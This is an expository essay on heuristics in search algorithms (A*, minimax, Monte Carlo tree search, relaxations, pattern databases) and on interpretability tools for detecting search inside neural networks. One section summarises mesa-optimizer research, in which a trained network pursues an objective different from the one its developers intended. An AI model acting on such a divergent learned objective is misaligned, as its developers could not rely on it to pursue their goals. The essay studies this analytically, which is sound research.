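# Cheap proxies for expensive computations, and whether they reveal search inside neural networks

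## The question and the background it needs

A search algorithm solves a problem by generating possible answers, or pieces of answers, and comparing them. Route planners and chess programs both do this. There are usually far more possible answers than any computer could check, so practical search programs substitute quick computations for slow ones. A route planner cannot determine the length of the shortest road to a destination before finding that road, but it can calculate the straight-line distance in a single step and use it to decide which roads to examine first. The length of the shortest road is the *expensive target*, the quantity we want but which would take too much computation to find exactly. The straight-line distance is a *cheap proxy*, a quantity that takes far less computation than the target and carries information about it.

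Programmers build such proxies into search programs, but nobody builds them into a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers adjusted by an automatic training process. Some networks play strong chess or solve hard puzzles with no search program attached, and one explanation is that training has produced a search procedure inside the network. Such a procedure would have limited computation, like any other, so it should also depend on proxies that take little computation. This raises the question of whether finding these proxies would reveal internal search. It might not, because a network that scored chess positions purely from the arrangement of the pieces, without representing any future moves, would also contain such a proxy but would not be searching.

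### Search problems, and why trying everything fails

A search problem consists of *states* (the situations that can arise), *actions* that lead from one state to another, a *cost* for each action, and a *goal*. These form a graph with states as nodes and actions as arrows, and a solution is a path from the start to the goal. In the map directions example from the textbook section *3.1 Problem Solving as Search*, a state includes the traveller's location, direction and means of transport, and the cost may be distance, time or energy. Search in this sense is computation that happens before anyone moves, so it doesn't include a robot lifting cushions to look for keys.

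The simplest method is to try every sequence of actions. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) estimated how long this would take in chess. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so a move by White and a reply by Black give roughly 10³ continuations, and a game of 40 such pairs gives 10¹²⁰. He wrote that a machine examining one continuation per microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, though the division gives about 10¹⁰⁶. The number of actions available in each state is the *branching factor*, and each further step multiplies the number of sequences by it. A computer a million times faster could search only two pairs of moves further in the same time. Shannon also considered a dictionary that lists the right move for every position, but rejected it because there are around 10⁴³ positions.

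### Heuristics and A*

The *cost-to-go* of a state, written h*, is the minimum cost of getting from that state to the goal. A program that had h* for every state could go straight to the goal without searching, as Kvarnström points out in *Heuristics for Forward State Space Search*. But finding optimal plans is provably hard in general, so computing h* must be hard too. A program could get h* by running a complete search from every state along the way, but *Problem-Solving Methods in Artificial Intelligence* notes that this would save no work.

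Programs therefore use an estimate. A *heuristic*, written h, is a cheap proxy for the cost-to-go. It is *admissible* if it never overestimates, so that h ≤ h* in every state. Straight-line distance is admissible for road travel, since no road between two towns is shorter than the straight line. (Many heuristics come, as this one does, from solving an easier version of the problem.)

Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, gave the classic method for using h, an algorithm named A*. It keeps a list of partial paths, the *frontier*, and gives each path a score

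f = g + h,

where g is the cost of the path so far and h is the heuristic value of the state at its end. A* repeatedly takes the path with the lowest f off the list. If that path ends at the goal, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it *expands* the path, which means that it adds every one-step extension to the frontier.

The textbook section *3.6 Informed (Heuristic) Search* illustrates the method with a small delivery map, where the start is A and the goal is G.

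| Node | Arrows out, with costs | h | h* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B (2), C (3), D (4) | 7 | 11 |
| B | E (2), F (3) | 5 | 12 |
| C | leads to a further region | 9 | at least 9 |
| D | H (4) | 6 | 7 |
| E | none | 3 | no route |
| F | D (2) | 5 | 9 |
| H | G (3) | 3 | 3 |
| G | goal | 0 | 0 |

A* has no access to the last column. It runs as follows.

| Path taken | Frontier afterwards, with f = g + h |
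|---|---|
| A | AB: 2+5=7; AD: 4+6=10; AC: 3+9=12 |
| AB | ABE: 4+3=7; ABF: 5+5=10; AD: 10; AC: 12 |
| ABE | dead end; ABF: 10; AD: 10; AC: 12 |
| ABF (wins the tie on lower h) | AD: 10; AC: 12; ABFD: 7+6=13 |
| AD | ADH: 8+3=11; AC: 12; ABFD: 13 |
| ADH | ADHG: 11+0=11; AC: 12; ABFD: 13 |
| ADHG | goal reached, cost 11 |

The heuristic was badly wrong about B and E, and A* wasted three expansions there. But it was good enough to rule out C. No route through C could be shorter than 12, so A* never entered the region beyond it, however large that region was. With h set to zero everywhere, which turns A* into Dijkstra's algorithm, the path to C would have scored 3 and A* would have had to expand C.

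The guarantee that the first route A* finds has the lowest cost depends on admissibility. If A* were about to accept a higher-cost route, some initial stretch of a lowest-cost route would still be on the frontier. Because h never overestimates, the f of that stretch could not exceed the lowest-cost route's total, which is less than the cost of the route about to be accepted, so A* would have extended that stretch first. The proof also needs finitely many arrows out of each node and a fixed positive minimum on their costs. If the heuristic overestimates, the argument fails and A* may return a higher-cost route.

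### Games against an opponent

In chess a plan has to work against the other player's replies, so the graph becomes a *game tree*, with the present position at the root, a branch for each legal move, and further branches for each reply. One move by one player is called a *ply*. The standard rule for choosing a move is *minimax*. The program scores the positions at the ends of the branches, then works backward, taking the lowest score wherever the opponent moves and the highest wherever the program moves. In Shannon's small illustration, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies hold White to +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move worth +1. The scores would be exact if the branches ran to the end of the game, but that is not feasible. Shannon therefore cut them off after a few plies and scored the positions there with a rough formula: 9 points for a queen,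 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, and 1 for a pawn, with small corrections for weak pawns and mobility. The formula is an easily computed proxy for the result under perfect play. Shannon noted that it is meaningless in the middle of an exchange of pieces, when one side may be a queen ahead for a single ply before the other recaptures.

*Monte Carlo tree search* grows its tree unevenly, putting more effort into moves that have done well so far. Browne, Powley and colleagues (2012), in *A Survey of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods*, credit it with spectacular success in computer Go. Each round has four phases. The program follows the existing tree down from the root (selection), adds a new position (expansion), estimates its value, classically by playing the game out with random moves (simulation), and updates the record of every position on the way back up (backpropagation). A common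 selection rule, which *Beyond Games* (2023) describes under its usual name UCT, picks the action a in state s with the highest value of

W(s,a)/N(s,a) + c·√(ln N(s) / N(s,a)),

where W counts wins, N counts visits and c is a constant. Take c = 1 and twelve visits so far. A move with 6 wins in 10 tries scores 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10, and a move with 1 win in 2 tries scores 0.50 + 1.11 = 1.61. The rule picks the less explored move, even though its record is slightly worse.

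### Networks and the tools for examining them

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers and passes them through a series of *layers*, each of which computes new numbers from the ones before. The intermediate numbers are the network's *activations*, and one run from input to output is a *forward pass*. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The model splits text into short units called tokens and holds a list of numbers for each. Each layer updates these lists, and a final step converts them into probabilities for the next token. To write a longer text, the model runs again for each new token.

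A* repeats its loop for as long as the problem requires, but a forward pass through a transformer has a fixed number of sequential steps. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022), an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, adds that different layers do not share weights, so a network that needed to score positions at several stages of a search would have to learn the scoring procedure separately for each stage. If transformers search, they probably do it quite differently from textbook algorithms.

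*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a neural network is easier to study than a brain because researchers can both observe its internal states and intervene on them. Three tools are common in tests for internal search.

A *probe* is a small model trained to read a particular piece of information from a network's activations. To build a probe for king safety in chess, a researcher runs the network on many positions, records the activations, labels each position, and fits a simple formula that predicts the label from the activations. NicholasKees and janus discuss this example, which comes from work on DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero. The prediction succeeded, but the probe might have picked up something correlated with king safety, such as the number of pieces on the board. A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information.

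*Activation patching* tests whether a network uses the information in its activations by replacing some of them with activations from another input and measuring what changes. Lincroft and colleagues run a language model on a prompt about the city the Eiffel Tower is in and save its activations. They then run it on a matching prompt about the Colosseum, which the model normally completes with "Rome", and overwrite the activations for one word at one layer with the saved ones. The model now answers "Paris", so the patched activations carried enough information about the landmark to change the answer.

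What a patch shows depends on its direction. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that copying activations from a working run into a spoiled one shows which parts suffice to restore a behaviour, while copying from a spoiled run into a working one shows which parts the behaviour needs. If either of two components is enough for the right answer, spoiling only one changes nothing, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that neither matters. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) quantifies the problem for interactions that a cubic polynomial can describe. Under simplified conditions, patching one site at a time misses 30% of the dimensions of that class with two sites and 71.4% with five. Those figures match a count of the terms that mix several sites, 3 out of 10 and 40 out of 56.

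*Ablation* is cruder than patching. It removes a component, usually by setting its activations to zero, to see what depends on it. If ablating a component makes a model complete the Colosseum prompt less well, the component may have held the landmark, or it may have held the fact that the sentence is in English. Patching can vary the landmark alone. Ablation can also understate a component's importance. In one well-studied task, a language model is told that John and Mary went to a store and that John gave something to someone, and it has to answer "Mary". When researchers ablate a component that copies the name, a backup component starts copying it instead. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which such backups compensated for about 70% of the loss.

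### Where the question came from

The question of internal search comes from AI safety. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) defined an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or the like for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap doesn't qualify, even though it reliably holds water in a bottle, because its designer did all the searching. They called a trained network that does search a *mesa-optimizer*, and worried that its objective might differ from the one its developers trained it on. For example, an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red might really be seeking red things. In a maze with blue doors, it would then pursue the wrong objects just as skilfully.

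They also had an argument for why training might produce search at all. Let training have a total effort P to spend, and let the network face N kinds of situation that each need a different response. If training spends K(x) of its effort on giving the network the ability to do x worth of searching for itself, each situation benefits from

(P − K(x))/N + x.

If P = 1000 and x = 20 uses up 500 of it (invented numbers), search does worse when N is 10 (70 against 100) and better when N is 100 (25 against 10). Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model and add that pressure to compute quickly works against search. They thought chess was a task that favors search, and that a plain network would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play it well.

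That is close to a testable prediction, but they conceded that it would be hard to tell whether a given network was a mesa-optimizer. Three years later, NicholasKees and janus wrote that we still "don't even know what 'search' is", and that they had no good picture of what a learned version would look like. It might, for instance, work through threats that any good plan must answer without ever listing candidate moves, so an experimenter who looked for candidate moves would find nothing. They also allowed that transformers might contain no search, only "a giant bag of heuristics". The definition is still in dispute; *Does it need to be either "pure search" or "no search"?* treats search as a matter of degree.

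That last phrase uses "heuristic" in a sense opposed to the one defined above, and the literature switches between the two without notice. Hubinger and colleagues use both within a page. They describe chess programs as tree search "with learned heuristics", meaning estimates that guide a search, and they contrast a mesa-optimizer with "a network of highly-tuned heuristics", meaning rules that replace search. From here on, *heuristic* means only h, the estimate of remaining cost, and *stored pattern* means a learned association from features of the present input to an answer, with no step that considers consequences. The distinction matters because a heuristic is part of a search, whereas stored patterns are the main rival explanation for a network that appears to search.

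## Checking that a proxy repays its cost

A heuristic is worth using only if it saves more time than it takes to compute. Suppose a program expands N states, each expansion takes time e, computing the proxy there takes time p, and any preparation before the search takes time S. Then

total time = N × (e + p) + S.

A* needs a value of h for every state it adds to the frontier, so p must include the time to estimate h for all the successors of the expanded state. A blind search that expands N₀ states takes time N₀ × e. If the proxy needs no preparation, it saves time when p is less than e × (N₀/N − 1). A proxy that halves the number of expansions therefore saves time if p is less than e, and one that cuts them to a hundredth saves time if p is less than 99e.

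Kvarnström illustrates the trade-off with invented figures for six heuristics of rising quality, where expanding a state always takes 100 microseconds.

| States expanded | Time to compute h, per state (µs) | Total time (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 10,100 |
| 20,000 | 10 | 2,200 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 2,200 |
| 500 | 10,000 | 5,050 |
| 200 | 100,000 | 20,020 |

A heuristic of middling accuracy gives the shortest total time. The most accurate heuristic expands by far the fewest states, but it takes twice as long overall as the crudest one.

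*A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, which introduced A*, discusses this problem using a town that lies x away from the goal in one direction and y in the perpendicular direction. The straight-line distance is √(x² + y²), but (x + y)/2 is easier to calculate and never larger than that distance, so it is admissible too. For x = 3 and y = 4, the two estimates are 5 and 3.5. With the lower estimate, A* may expand a few more nodes but still do less computation overall.

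Preparation can save time overall when a program has many problems to solve. A table that takes an hour to build and saves one second per problem makes up for its build time after 3,600 problems. Spreading one large computation over many later uses is called *amortisation*.

### The proof that A* returns a lowest-cost route

The accounting assumes that the faster search still gives the right answer. To guarantee this for A* with an admissible heuristic h, we still need to prove that some initial stretch of a lowest-cost route is always on the frontier until A* finds the whole route, and that A* eventually stops. Let R be a lowest-cost route from the start to the goal, C* its cost, and δ the minimum cost of an arrow, and assume that h is never negative.

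1. Until A* takes R itself off the frontier, some initial stretch of R is on the frontier. At first this is the start alone. Whenever A* removes a stretch of R, it adds every one-step extension, and one of those is the next stretch of R.
2. If this stretch ends at state n and has cost g, the rest of R is a cheapest way from n to the goal, so f = g + h(n) ≤ g + h*(n) = C*.
3. A* always takes the path with the lowest score, so every path it takes has f ≤ C*. The cost of such a path is also at most C*, so it has at most C*/δ arrows. With finitely many arrows out of each state, there are only finitely many paths that short, and A* takes each of them once, so it must eventually take one that ends at the goal.
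4. At the goal h is zero, so the score of that path is its full cost, which by step 3 is at most C*.

The original paper describes a version of A* that keeps only the shortest path found so far to each state. It may have to expand a state again if a shorter path to it turns up later. This never happens if the heuristic is *consistent*, which means that for any two states m and n, h(m) is never greater than the distance from m to n plus h(n). Straight-line distance is consistent. The paper's example of an inconsistent heuristic gives the start an estimate of 8 and a town 6 units away an estimate of 1. The town's score is then 6 + 1 = 7, although the start's estimate had already ruled out any route shorter than 8.

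### Dominance, and the 8-puzzle figures

One admissible heuristic *dominates* another if its value is at least as high in every state. Suppose h₂ dominates h₁ and both are consistent. A* must expand every state it can reach with g + h below C*, because such a state might lie on a better route. Any state that meets this condition under h₂ also meets it under h₁, so A* never expands more states with h₂ than with h₁, except perhaps among states where g + h equals C*.

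A similar argument shows that A* makes the best use of the available information. A method that skips a state n whose score is below C* can't guarantee a lowest-cost route, because the same information allows the remaining cost from n to be as low as h(n). On a map where it was that low, the method would miss the best route.

The result covers only methods whose information is a lower bound on remaining cost. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024) describes a tree with 2¹⁰⁰ end points, one of which is the solution. Halfway down, 1,000 states are visibly marked, and the solution lies below one of them. A program can find all the marked states and search below each one by visiting about 1001 × 2⁵¹ states, a tiny fraction of the tree. A* cannot in general use such marks without losing its guarantee.

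The standard demonstration of dominance uses the 8-puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three frame with one empty square. One heuristic counts the misplaced tiles, and another, *Manhattan distance*, adds up how many rows and columns each tile is from its proper place. Both come from easier versions of the puzzle, and both are admissible because a move shifts one tile by one square. Manhattan distance dominates because every misplaced tile is at least one square from its proper place.

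The third edition of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* compares them with iterative deepening, a blind search that tries all sequences of one move, then starts again with all sequences of two, and so on. The figures are the average number of nodes generated over 100 puzzles of each solution length.

| Moves in shortest solution | Blind search | A*, misplaced tiles | A*, Manhattan distance |
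|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 112 | 13 | 12 |
| 8 | 6,384 | 39 | 25 |
| 10 | 47,127 | 93 | 39 |
| 12 | 3,644,035 | 227 | 73 |
| 16 | not given | 1,301 | 211 |
| 20 | not given | 7,276 | 676 |
| 24 | not given | 39,135 | 1,641 |

The blind figure for 12 moves is probably a misprint. The count grows about sevenfold from 8 moves to 10, then 77-fold from 10 to 12. The book also gives an *effective branching factor* for each entry, the value of b for which a uniform tree of depth d would contain as many nodes as the search generated:

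N + 1 = 1 + b + b² + … + b^d,

where N is now the number of nodes generated. For this entry the book gives b = 2.78, which corresponds to about 330,000 nodes, less than a tenth of the printed number. The book's claim that Manhattan distance is 50,000 times more efficient at this depth should then be closer to 5,000. Even that flatters the heuristic. The puzzle has only 9!/2 = 181,440 reachable states, so the blind search must be generating many of them repeatedly. The fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence A Modern Approach* uses breadth-first search as its baseline instead, which explores outward one step at a time.

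The comparison between the two heuristics doesn't depend on that entry. At 24 moves, Manhattan distance reduces the number of nodes by a factor of 24, so it saves time unless each node takes at least 24 times as long to process. At 4 moves it saves one node in 13, and a slowdown of about 8% would cancel the gain. A better heuristic therefore matters most on hard problems. *tilesOutOfPlace vs. sumManhattan* shows the same widening gap in single puzzles, where the two heuristics need 21 and 18 queue operations for a 5-move solution, but 299 and 75 for a 13-move one.

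Often neither of two admissible heuristics dominates the other. A program can then compute both and take the larger value in each state. This maximum is also admissible and dominates both, but the program has to compute two heuristics for each state. The fourth edition of the textbook suggests picking one of the heuristics at random for each state. This can make the estimates inconsistent, but in practice it usually solves problems faster.

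### Branch and bound

Pohl (1970) distinguished two ways of helping a search: restricting the region searched and searching in a good order. *Branch and bound* mainly restricts the region. It divides the possible answers into groups, computes a bound on the best answer each group could contain, and discards any group whose bound is no better than an answer already found.

Suppose a knapsack can carry a weight of 10, and we want to fill it with the most valuable selection of these items.

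| Item | Value | Weight | Value per unit of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 5 | 10 |
| B | 36 | 4 | 9 |
| C | 28 | 4 | 7 |
| D | 12 | 3 | 4 |

Four items have 16 subsets. The *greedy* method finds a quick first answer by taking items in decreasing order of value per unit of weight, as long as they fit. It takes A and B, for a total value of 86 and a total weight of 9, and then nothing else fits. We don't yet know whether 86 is the best possible value.

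To get a bound, pretend that items can be cut into pieces. The best selection is then easy to find: take items in the same order and cut the last one to fill the remaining space. Every selection of whole items is still allowed in this easier problem, so its best value can't be lower than the true one. (When we are maximising, the safe side for a bound is above.)

For the 8 subsets that leave out A, the bound is calculated by taking all of B and C, with total weight 8, and two thirds of D, which gives 36 + 28 + 8 = 72. This is less than 86, so none of these subsets can be the best. For the 4 subsets that contain A but not B, the bound is calculated by taking A and C, with total weight 9, and one third of D, which gives 50 + 28 + 4 = 82. This is also less than 86, so these two short calculations rule out 12 of the 16 subsets. The remaining 4 contain both A and B, and adding C, D or both makes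 the knapsack too heavy. This proves that 86 is the best possible value.

With four items, the bound saves little, and checking all 16 subsets might be just as quick. But with 40 items, a single bound calculation involving at most 39 items could rule out every subset without the first item. There are 2³⁹ of these, or about 550 billion.

### How proxies disappoint

A heuristic that overestimates can make A* return a route that isn't the shortest. Suppose one route goes through town X, with legs of 4 and 6, and another goes through town Y, with legs of 5 and 7. If the heuristic estimates the remaining distance as 9 from X and 6 from Y, adding the first legs gives scores of 13 and 11. A* expands Y first, finds the route of length 12, and returns it without expanding X because 12 is less than 13, so it misses the route of length 10.

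Some programmers accept this risk for the sake of speed. The original A* paper suggests x + y as an estimate for road distance, because roads are usually much longer than the straight line. This usually gives the shortest route, but not always. *Weighted A\** limits how much longer the route can be. It scores each path by g + w × h, where h is admissible and w is at least 1, and *Faster Than Weighted A\** (2008) notes that its solution is at most w times as long as the shortest. A small change to the proof above shows why. The stretch of R on the frontier now has a score of at most w × C*, so A* can't return a route longer than that. Searches that use estimates learned from examples generally have no such guarantee.

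An accurate heuristic can also take too long to compute to be useful, as in the last row of Kvarnström's table. Helmert and Röger (2008), in *How Good is Almost Perfect?*, showed that even a fast, almost perfect heuristic often would not solve the problem. They studied A* with the heuristic h* − c, which subtracts a small constant c from the true remaining cost h* and is set to zero where it would be negative. They counted the states with a score below the optimal cost, all of which A* has to expand to rule out a lower-cost plan.

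In Gripper, one of their problems, a robot with two arms carries balls from one room to another. With 16 balls, the shortest plan has 47 actions and there are 10,092,544 reachable states. If the heuristic is too low by one action, A* must expand 5,046,269 of those states. If it is too low by three, A* must expand all but 34, so it has essentially no advantage over blind search.

This happens because the robot can move the balls in many equally good orders. When the number of balls is even, nearly every state with an even number of balls in each room lies on some optimal plan. Any state on an optimal plan satisfies g + h* = C*, so an estimate that is one too low gives the state a score of C* − 1, and A* has to expand it. These states make up about half of all states, whose number grows exponentially with the number of balls.

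Other problems behave similarly. In one, a robot has to move the top block of a tower to the bottom. With 15 blocks, A* expands 103,071,652 states even when its heuristic has an error of only one. Pohl had proved earlier that a constant error leads to only a linear number of expansions if there is a single goal state and only one path to each state. Helmert and Röger point out that all the common planning benchmarks violate the second condition.

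Helmert and Röger's result concerns searches that must prove a plan optimal. Programs that accept any valid plan solved all 20 of the standard Gripper problems in a few milliseconds, while two of the best optimal planners of the time solved no more than 8. Optimal planners can also overcome this difficulty without a better heuristic. If they treat the balls as interchangeable, they can solve Gripper problems of any size in polynomial time. Helmert and Röger also cite a solver for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a maze, that solved 5 of 90 test problems with its basic search and 57 after its developers added other improvements to the search.

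### Cheapness, accuracy and effect on the decision

These cases involve three qualities of a proxy that are easy to confuse. *Computation saved* is how much less computation the proxy takes than the target. *Accuracy* is how close the proxy's value is to the target's. *Effect on the decision* is how the proxy changes what the program does next, such as which state it expands or which group of answers it discards.

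In the knapsack example, the best selection without A is worth 64, so the bound of 72 was 8 too high, but a perfect bound would have led to the same decision. Adding up the values of B, C and D and ignoring their weights gives a much cruder bound of 76, which would also have led to the same decision because it is still below 86. The crude method fails on the next group, the subsets with A but not B, where it gives 90, which is too high to rule anything out. The accuracy a proxy needs therefore depends on how close the decision is.

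A less accurate estimate can even lead to a better choice. Kvarnström describes a program that always moves to the neighbouring state with the lowest h. One first move allows a plan of cost 55, and another leads to a cost of at least 62. Suppose one heuristic rates these moves at 58 and 57, and a second rates them at 5 and 6 (invented numbers). The program picks the worse move using the first heuristic, which is off by no more than 5, and the better move using the second, which is off by at least 50. This happens because the program uses only the order of the estimates. A* adds h to the cost so far, so the size of the estimates also affects its choices.

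A proxy's effect on a decision depends on the procedure that uses the proxy, so comparing the proxy's values with the target cannot measure it. Measuring it requires changing the proxy's value, holding everything else fixed, and checking whether the program's decision changes.

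## Deriving proxies by simplifying the problem

A* needs an admissible heuristic to guarantee a lowest-cost route. Nobody can check admissibility by comparing the heuristic with the cost-to-go in every state, because that cost is unknown for almost all of them. Yet people quickly accept that Manhattan distance is admissible for the 8-puzzle. Pearl (1983), in *On the Discovery and Generation of Certain Heuristics*, tried to explain why. He suggested that they imagine an easier puzzle, in which each tile can slide to its place without regard to the others. The Manhattan distance is exactly the number of moves needed to solve that puzzle. The real puzzle can't take fewer, because the tiles get in each other's way.

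A *relaxation* is an easier version of a problem, made by dropping some of its constraints. Pearl turned the idea into a general method of dropping constraints, finding the cost of the best solution to the relaxation, and using that cost as the heuristic for the original problem.

### From the move rule to a heuristic

In the 8-puzzle, a tile on square y can move to square z if z is empty and adjacent to y. Deleting these conditions, separately or together, gives three relaxations.

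| Condition deleted | What a tile can do | Cost of the best relaxed solution |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Jump to any square | Number of misplaced tiles |
| z is empty | Move to any adjacent square, even an occupied one | Manhattan distance |
| y and z are adjacent | Jump into the empty square from anywhere | Gaschnig's heuristic |

Without either condition, each misplaced tile needs one jump, so the minimum number of moves is the number of misplaced tiles. If tiles can share squares but must still move one square at a time, we get the easier puzzle described above, and the minimum number of moves is the Manhattan distance.

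The remaining relaxation is a sorting problem. Whenever the empty square is some tile's goal position, that tile moves there. If the empty square is already in its own goal position, any misplaced tile moves into it. Gaschnig's heuristic is the number of moves this takes to solve the puzzle. Pearl notes that Gaschnig introduced it only in 1979, eleven years after A*, and that it is only slightly better than counting misplaced tiles. But it can give a higher estimate than Manhattan distance. Suppose a puzzle is solved, with the empty square in a corner, except that neighbouring tiles 1 and 2 are exchanged, and so are tiles 7 and 8. Four tiles are each one square out of place, so Manhattan distance and the count of misplaced tiles are both 4. Gaschnig's heuristic gives 6, because exchanging two tiles through the empty square takes three moves.

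The method also works outside puzzles. A travelling salesman who has visited some cities needs the shortest path through the rest and back home. This path must connect all the cities and use exactly two links at each city along the way. Dropping the two-link condition leaves the problem of finding the shortest network that connects the cities, which a program can solve in about N² steps for N cities. If the connection requirement is dropped instead, the solution may consist of separate loops, and finding the best one takes about N³ steps. The lengths of both solutions are admissible heuristics for the original problem, whose known exact algorithms take exponential time in the worst case.

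Deleting a condition never removes a move, so every solution to the original problem also solves the relaxation at the same cost. The relaxation therefore can't overestimate the original problem's minimum cost. The bound in the knapsack example was safe for the same reason.

The resulting heuristic is also consistent. In the relaxed problem, one can get from state m to the goal by going to state n first and then taking the shortest relaxed route from n. The first part is no longer than the original distance d(m,n), and the second has length h(n). Since h(m) is the length of the shortest relaxed route from m, h(m) ≤ d(m,n) + h(n), which is the condition for consistency. Pearl thought this explained why people find it hard to invent a heuristic that is admissible but inconsistent.

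Dropping constraints doesn't always make a problem easier to solve. Pearl's example is an 8-puzzle in which tiles can also jump across the main diagonals. Solutions may be shorter, but there are more moves to consider at each step, and finding the best solution may take just as long.

### Valtorta's theorem

If a relaxation has no quick solution, a program could find its optimal cost by searching. Valtorta (1983), in *A Result on the Computational Complexity of Heuristic Estimates for the A\* Algorithm*, proved that this saves no work if the search is blind. Holte, Perez and colleagues, in *Hierarchical A\**, later extended the theorem to other kinds of simplification.

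Suppose each state S of the original problem corresponds to a state φ(S) of a simplified problem, and distances in the simplified problem are never longer than the original ones. Let d(A,B) be the original distance from A to B, and C\* the distance from the start to the goal. A blind search, here Dijkstra's algorithm, must expand every state whose distance from the start is less than C\*. The theorem concerns A* when it computes each heuristic value h by blind search in the simplified problem:

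*For every state S that a blind search of the original problem must expand, either A\* expands S or one of the searches in the simplified problem expands φ(S).*

The proof considers what A* did with S.

1. If A* expanded S, there is nothing to prove.
2. If A* put S on the frontier but never expanded it, it must have computed h(S). That search began at φ(S), so it expanded φ(S) first. (The exception is when φ(S) is already the simplified goal. Then h(S) = 0, the score of S is below C\*, and A* must have expanded S after all.)
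3. If A* never reached S, follow a cheapest path from the start to S, and let M be the first state on it that A* didn't expand. A* must have left M on the frontier because its score was too high: d(start,M) + h(M) ≥ C\*. But S is closer to the start than the goal is, so d(start,M) + d(M,S) < C\*. Together these give d(M,S) < h(M). In the simplified problem, φ(S) is therefore closer to φ(M) than the goal is, so the blind search that computed h(M) must have expanded φ(S).

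A relaxation that only adds moves leaves every state distinct, so φ(S) = S. Every state that blind search would have expanded must then be expanded at least once, in either the original problem or the relaxed one, so the total number of expansions can't be lower than for blind search.

The theorem measures work by the number of expansions rather than time, and an expansion in the simplified problem counts as much as one in the original. Valtorta called this a "remarkable shortcoming" of the measure. A program could still save time if expansions in the simplified problem were much faster.

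Hansson, Mayer and Valtorta (1992), in *A New Result on the Complexity of Heuristic Estimates for the A\* Algorithm*, asked whether a chain of relaxations could do better than a single one. One relaxation of the 8-puzzle colours the squares like a checkerboard and lets a tile jump into the empty square from any square of the other colour. This is closer to the real puzzle than Gaschnig's relaxation, so its optimal cost, h₁, is at least as accurate, but nobody knew how to find h₁ without searching. A program could use Gaschnig's heuristic, h₂, to speed up that search, or it could skip the checkerboard version and use h₂ directly on the real puzzle.

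They proved that the direct method is at least as good. With h₂ alone, A* must expand every state S for which d(start,S) + h₂(S) < C\*. If the program that uses h₁ doesn't expand S in the original problem, there is again a state M on a cheapest path to S with d(start,M) + h₁(M) ≥ C\*. Therefore d(M,S) + h₂(S) < h₁(M), so the search that computes h₁(M) must expand S. Valtorta's theorem for relaxations is the special case where h₂ is zero everywhere. The new result doesn't cover states whose score exactly equals C\*, where the order of expansion can favour either method.

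A program can still benefit from simplification by using a relaxation that splits into independent parts, merging many states into one, or computing the heuristic once and reusing it for many problems.

### Splitting the problem into parts

Manhattan distance needs no search because the tiles in its relaxation don't interact. Tiles can share squares in the relaxed puzzle, so it has 9⁸ arrangements, about 43 million, compared with 181,440 reachable positions in the real one. But each tile can be solved separately and has only 9 possible squares, so the eight problems have 72 states in total. Even these need no search, since counting rows and columns gives the answer directly. Pearl calls problems that split up this way *decomposable*, and proposed that a program look for heuristics by deleting conditions until the problem is decomposable.

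A program can compute the length of an optimal plan without planning. Manhattan distance is the length of the shortest solution to the relaxed puzzle, but a program computes it without considering any sequence of moves.

Splitting a problem helps only if the parts are easy enough to solve. Hansson and colleagues describe a relaxation of the 8-puzzle that allows a horizontal move only into the column containing the empty square, and a vertical move only into its row. This splits the puzzle into one problem about columns and another about rows, and the resulting heuristic is never lower than Manhattan distance. But solving each part still requires a search, and the whole program took about six times as long as it did with Manhattan distance alone.

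### Merging states

If many original states correspond to one simplified state, expanding the simplified state once can replace expanding all of them. Holte and colleagues illustrate this with a grid of 100 by 100 points, where the task is to get from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. A blind search must expand the 4,950 points that are closer to the start than the goal is. Ignoring the vertical coordinate turns each column into a single state. Searching the resulting line takes 99 expansions and gives the horizontal distance to the goal from every column. With this distance as its heuristic, A* expands only the 99 points along the bottom edge before reaching the goal, for a total of 198 expansions instead of 4,950.

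The simplification was perfect for that task, because the best route never needs to move vertically. Holte and colleagues also tested a program that merges states automatically. It repeatedly picks the state with the most neighbours and groups it with the states around it. They tested it on eight problems, with 200 pairs of start and goal for each. At first it did much worse than blind search, because it repeatedly searched the same merged states for different heuristic values. In the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, it expanded over 17 times as many states as blind search.

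The researchers then made the program store what it learned in each search, including any optimal routes it found. It now needed fewer expansions than blind search in five of the eight problems, and in all eight once they also chose the best group size for each problem. The gains in time were much smaller because managing the searches took extra work. The final version was faster than blind search in only three problems and slower in the other five.

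Larger groups make the simplified problem quicker to search but the heuristic less accurate. Haslum and Helmert (2008) roughly estimate the heuristic's typical value as the logarithm of the number of states in the simplified problem, with the branching factor as the base. If the branching factor is 10, a simplified problem with a tenth as many states gives estimates about one move lower.

### Pattern databases for Rubik's Cube

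When many problems share a goal, a program can solve the simplified problem from every state in advance and store the solution lengths in a table, called a *pattern database*. Other researchers introduced this method for a sliding-tile puzzle, and Korf (1997), in *Finding Optimal Solutions to Rubik's Cube Using Pattern Databases*, used it to find the first optimal solutions to randomly scrambled cubes.

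The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ reachable states. It has 8 corner pieces and 12 edge pieces, and each turn of a face moves four of each. Ignoring the edges leaves 8! × 3⁷ = 88,179,840 arrangements of the corners. Korf's program started from the solved cube, worked outward through all of these, and recorded the fewest turns needed to solve each one. None needs more than 11, so each entry fits in four bits and the whole table takes 42 megabytes. About 490 billion states of the full cube share each entry.

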